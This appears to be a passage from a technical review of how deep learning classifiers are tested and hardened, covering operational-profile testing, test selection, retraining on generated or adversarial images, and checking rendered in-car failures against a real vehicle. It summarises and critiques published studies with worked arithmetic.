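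*Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) describes a trade-off between exposing many failures and using representative tests. Its method, DeepEST, selects inputs from an operational dataset to find many failures while still estimating accuracy closely.

For example, suppose a tester has 10,000 images from users, and the classifier is unsure about 1,000 of them. The tester labels 100 of the unsure images and 100 of the rest, and finds 20 errors in the first group and one in the second. The raw error rate is 21/200, or 10.5%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives an estimated 200 + 90 = 290 errors, or 2.9%. The tester can't make the same correction for a generated image without knowing how often users would supply one like it.

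Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, apply the idea of an operational profile to neural networks. They want tools to look for failures that are relatively likely to occur in use. This is stricter than requiring realism, because a natural-looking input, such as an outlined digit, may still be very rare. They propose choosing seeds that are both common in use and prone to failure, then searching for natural-looking failures around each one. They warn that training data may be a poor guide to what is common, because developers often collect similar numbers of examples for each class.

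Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, turned this proposal into a working tool. They measure a model's overall robustness as

*R* = ∑ *p*(η) *r*(η)

where η is a small region around an image, *p*(η) is the probability that an input falls in it, and *r*(η) is the probability that the model labels an input from that region correctly. The tool picks seeds from regions with a high *p* and signs of a low *r*. Its genetic search then alternates between causing an error and keeping the image close to its seed. Huang and colleagues report that repairing the failures it finds improves robustness more than repairing those from tools that ignore these probabilities. However, they estimate *p* from the training data, so the weights may not match actual use.

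A set of tests that serves one purpose well may not serve another. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods of choosing which existing inputs to label, across 1,640 experimental settings. Methods that favour varied inputs estimated accuracy better than methods designed to estimate it. Other methods also chose better retraining data than the methods designed to choose it. To measure fault-finding, Zhang and colleagues counted groups of similar errors as well as single errors, because many errors can have one cause. The 40 outlined digits would probably count as one fault if similar errors were grouped.

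### Retraining on generated images

Yu and colleagues built RiskyDiff to find errors while keeping images in their intended class. They also tested whether training on its images improves a classifier. They added generated images to the original training data (12,000 for CIFAR-100, 840 for PACS and 7,200 for NICO++), retrained four classifiers per dataset and repeated each run three times.

For PACS, the classifiers were trained on art and tested on photographs, cartoons and sketches. For NICO++, they were trained on images from four settings, such as autumn and grass, and tested on two new ones, outdoor and water. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four classifiers.

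| Added to the training data | CIFAR-100 | PACS, new styles | NICO++, familiar settings | NICO++, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.4% | 75.0% | 84.3% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary images from Stable-unCLIP | 78.9% | 75.0% | 84.3% | 71.7% |
| AdvDiffuser's images | 78.3% | 75.5% | 81.8% | 71.7% |
| AdvDiff's images | 78.3% | 74.6% | 81.2% | 71.5% |
| RiskyDiff's images | 79.4% | 80.3% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

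RiskyDiff's images improved accuracy in every column, most of all on new styles. Ordinary images from the same diffusion model helped little, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gains. RiskyDiff uses validation images to choose its embeddings, and Yu and colleagues measure accuracy in familiar settings on a held-out validation set. If the two sets overlap, the gains in familiar settings may be slightly too high, but the overlap would not explain the gains in new settings.

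Yu and colleagues attribute the losses from AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff to wrong labels. Wrong labels would harm training, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect because the tools differ in several ways. Yu and colleagues also did not report retraining on RiskyDiff images made without its class-name term.

The failure rates also fit this explanation poorly. Clearly mislabelled images, such as a tiger labelled "cat", should raise the raw failure rate. On NICO++, AdvDiff's images caused raw failures 16% of the time on average and AdvDiffuser's 34%, yet retraining on AdvDiff's images lowered accuracy in familiar settings slightly more. Some of these results varied by about two percentage points between runs, so it is uncertain which tool's images lowered accuracy more. Unnatural textures or a lack of variety could have caused part of the loss. Researchers could measure the effect of wrong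 labels by having people label a sample of each tool's images, then retraining without the mislabelled ones.

### TwinFuzz and samples near the boundary

In *TWINFUZZ*, Dai, Mo and colleagues retrained classifiers on samples that they expected to lie near the learned boundary. Their aim was to make the classifiers resist attacks. The tool, TwinFuzz, works as follows:

1. Standard attacks produce altered images.
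2. A resistant classifier, which has already trained on attacked images, and a vulnerable one both label each image. TwinFuzz keeps the images on which they agree.
3. It discards images whose structural similarity to the original is too low.
4. It alters the remaining images further, following a gradient that raises the resistant classifier's loss, its sensitivity to small changes and the entropy of its predictions.
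5. The resistant classifier trains on the results, which amount to 10% of the original training set.

Step 2 assumes that the vulnerable classifier usually misclassifies an attacked image. If the resistant classifier gives the same answer, Dai and colleagues infer that it is wrong too and that the image is probably near its decision boundary. But the classifiers may also agree because the attack failed or because the image's true class has changed. Dai and colleagues didn't measure the distance to the boundary or ask people to check the labels.

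The table shows accuracy on attacked images, averaged over 11 combinations of dataset and classifier. DeepFool, BIM and MIM are attacks, and RobOT is an earlier testing tool built to improve robustness.

| Training | DeepFool | BIM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant classifier before further training | 28.6% | 48.1% | 45.5% |
| With DeepXplore's images | 24.5% | 24.3% | 23.8% |
| With RobOT's images | 46.9% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
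| With TwinFuzz's images | 65.8% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| TwinFuzz without the agreement check | 46.9% | 55.0% | 53.0% |
| TwinFuzz without the similarity filter | 46.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% |

Both filters helped. TwinFuzz also beat RobOT by 13 to 17 percentage points when the test used a different attack from the one that supplied the starting images. In a harder test on PACS, with paintings as an unfamiliar style, TwinFuzz improved accuracy under attack by only 0.4 to 3.7 points.

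The similarity filter keeps images that are structurally close to the original, and the attacks in the final test also stay close to the original. The filter therefore makes the training images more like the test images, so its benefit isn't general evidence that realism helps. Even a realistic photograph of the same object from another angle would fail the filter.

The attack-resistant classifiers were less accurate on unaltered images than the original classifiers in all 13 combinations that Dai and colleagues list, by up to 1.6 points. Some of this loss may come from the earlier training on attacked images. For a classifier that rarely faces an attacker, even a small loss on ordinary images could outweigh the gain in resistance.

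### Training on unrealistic attacks

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked whether training on unrealistic examples, which take little computation to generate, can protect a classifier against realistic attacks. They trained some classifiers of text, network traffic and Windows programs on unrealistic examples and others on the same number of realistic ones. For text, DeepWordBug generated the unrealistic examples by inserting typing errors such as "pKorly", and TextFooler generated the realistic ones by substituting synonyms. They tested the text classifiers against PWWS, an attack that also substitutes synonyms.

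For traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the unrealistic attack changed the measurements freely, while the realistic attack, FENCE, kept them consistent with one another. For malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, edited real programs and checked that they still worked. The table gives accuracy under a realistic attack.

| Task | No special training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
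|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris dataset) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Unrealistic examples gave full protection for botnet traffic, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Using four times as many didn't improve the results for text or malware.

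Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how realistic and unrealistic attacks change an input. The average cosine similarity between the two changes, where 1 means exactly the same direction, was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnet traffic, about 0.9 for the two text tasks they measured, and only 0.39 for malware. In the botnet data, both attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. For malware, AIMED's edits were far larger than those of the unrealistic attacks and changed a different combination of features.

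Following formal rules was not enough to make the examples useful. MoEvA2, one of the attacks on the malware classifier, produced examples that met every constraint the researchers had written down, such as keeping a total consistent with its parts, but did not resemble what a working attack would do. Training on these examples left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly below the starting point.

Realistic examples take much longer to generate. AIMED took 45.3 seconds for each one, compared with 0.002 seconds for the simplest unrealistic attack. At those speeds, generating 1,500 training examples would take 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with the simplest attack. For malware, the slower method improved accuracy by 19 percentage points. For botnet traffic, the realistic attack took about eight times as long as the unrealistic one and brought no improvement on this test.

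The term "realistic" overstates how natural the text attacks are, since TextFooler's edits often added grammatical errors and made readers suspect that a computer was involved. TextFooler's advantage may come mainly from using the same kind of edit as the test attack. The botnet and malware results similarly favour realistic examples, because the same tool supplied both the training examples and the final test.

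### Recreating generated scenes in a car

A generated failure matters more if the model makes the same mistake in the physical world. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) checked whether this happens with a system that answers questions about a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. Their generator renders scenes from a list of settings, including the driver's build, the lighting and the position of a suitcase. The settings also determine the correct answers. A genetic search changes the settings to cause errors.

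The researchers recreated 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle. The system had passed some of these scenes and failed others. Three people played the drivers, a doll stood in for the baby, and the objects were real. Three other people judged by majority vote that every pair of rendered and real pictures showed the same scene. The researchers then gave each picture to a BMW prototype three times and took its most frequent answer to each question.

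Across 12 features, such as the driver's expression and the direction of the baby seat, the system was right on both the rendered picture and the one from the car, or wrong on both, in 89% of cases. This figure includes the features that the system got right both times, so it doesn't measure how many failures recurred. If the system was wrong about 20% of features in each kind of picture, 89% agreement would mean that 72.5% of the errors on rendered pictures also occurred in the car. If it was wrong about 10%, only 45% of the errors would have recurred. Without the error rates, 89% agreement doesn't support the researchers' statement that the failures "largely transfer to physical settings".

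The system's results differed in only 2% of cases for expression, gender and the presence of a phone, but they differed more often for suitcases partly hidden by the front seats and for dark seat belts on black shirts. A developer might therefore trust some kinds of rendered failure after a small physical check, but physically recreate other kinds before acting on them.

Sorokin and Friedl also tried to make the rendered pictures look more like photographs. Transferring the colours and blur of a real picture raised agreement by 2.6%, perhaps because it hid details in the rendering that were also invisible in the car. The FID improved only from 159.5 to 151.9, so the pictures remained far from the real ones by that measure. More powerful image generators produced more photographic results but sometimes moved the driver's arms or the camera. When that happened, the original settings no longer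 described the picture, so the labels from rendering were no longer reliable.

### Cheap tests and determined attackers

An unrealistic test can be a sensible first choice if it is cheap and exposes the same weakness. For a single failure region, Frankl and colleagues show that debug testing is better when roughly

*d* × *T*_D > *q* × *T*_R

where *T*_D and *T*_R are the numbers of debug and operational tests that the budget allows. The same comparison works for two generators. In the 2024 benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, the adversarial network made a handwritten digit about 1,400 times as fast as the diffusion model. If computing time were the only cost, its images could each be 1,000 times less likely to expose a defect and still expose it sooner. The advantage shrinks if people have to inspect many false failures along the way.

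Inspection matters less when the test only has to show that something is wrong with the model. Sinvad's success rate rose as Kang and colleagues mixed up more training labels, although nobody had checked its individual images. A developer could use such a signal to decide which parts of the training data to examine. For retraining, Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest trying a small number of unrealistic examples first. In their experiments, examples that didn't help in small numbers didn't help in larger numbers either.

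The weights change when there is an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs as ordinary users do. Zhao and colleagues exclude malicious attacks from their method because it is hard to describe an attacker's behaviour with a probability distribution. In the example with handwritten digits, outlined digits cause one error in 100,000 uses. If an attacker discovers this weakness and sends outlined digits as 1% of all inputs, the error rate from them rises to about one in 100. They then matter as much as the crossed 7s, and the generator that easily found the weakness is useful.

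An attacker still has to meet some constraints. Edited malware must run, and an altered insult must still be understood as an insult, though neither has to resemble anything an ordinary user would send. The defender's other software can impose further limits. When Dyrmishi and colleagues ran successful text attacks through a proofreading tool, it filtered 87.4% of those from DeepWordBug but only 7.3% of those from TextFooler. A system that corrects spelling before classifying a message therefore has much less reason to train on typing errors.
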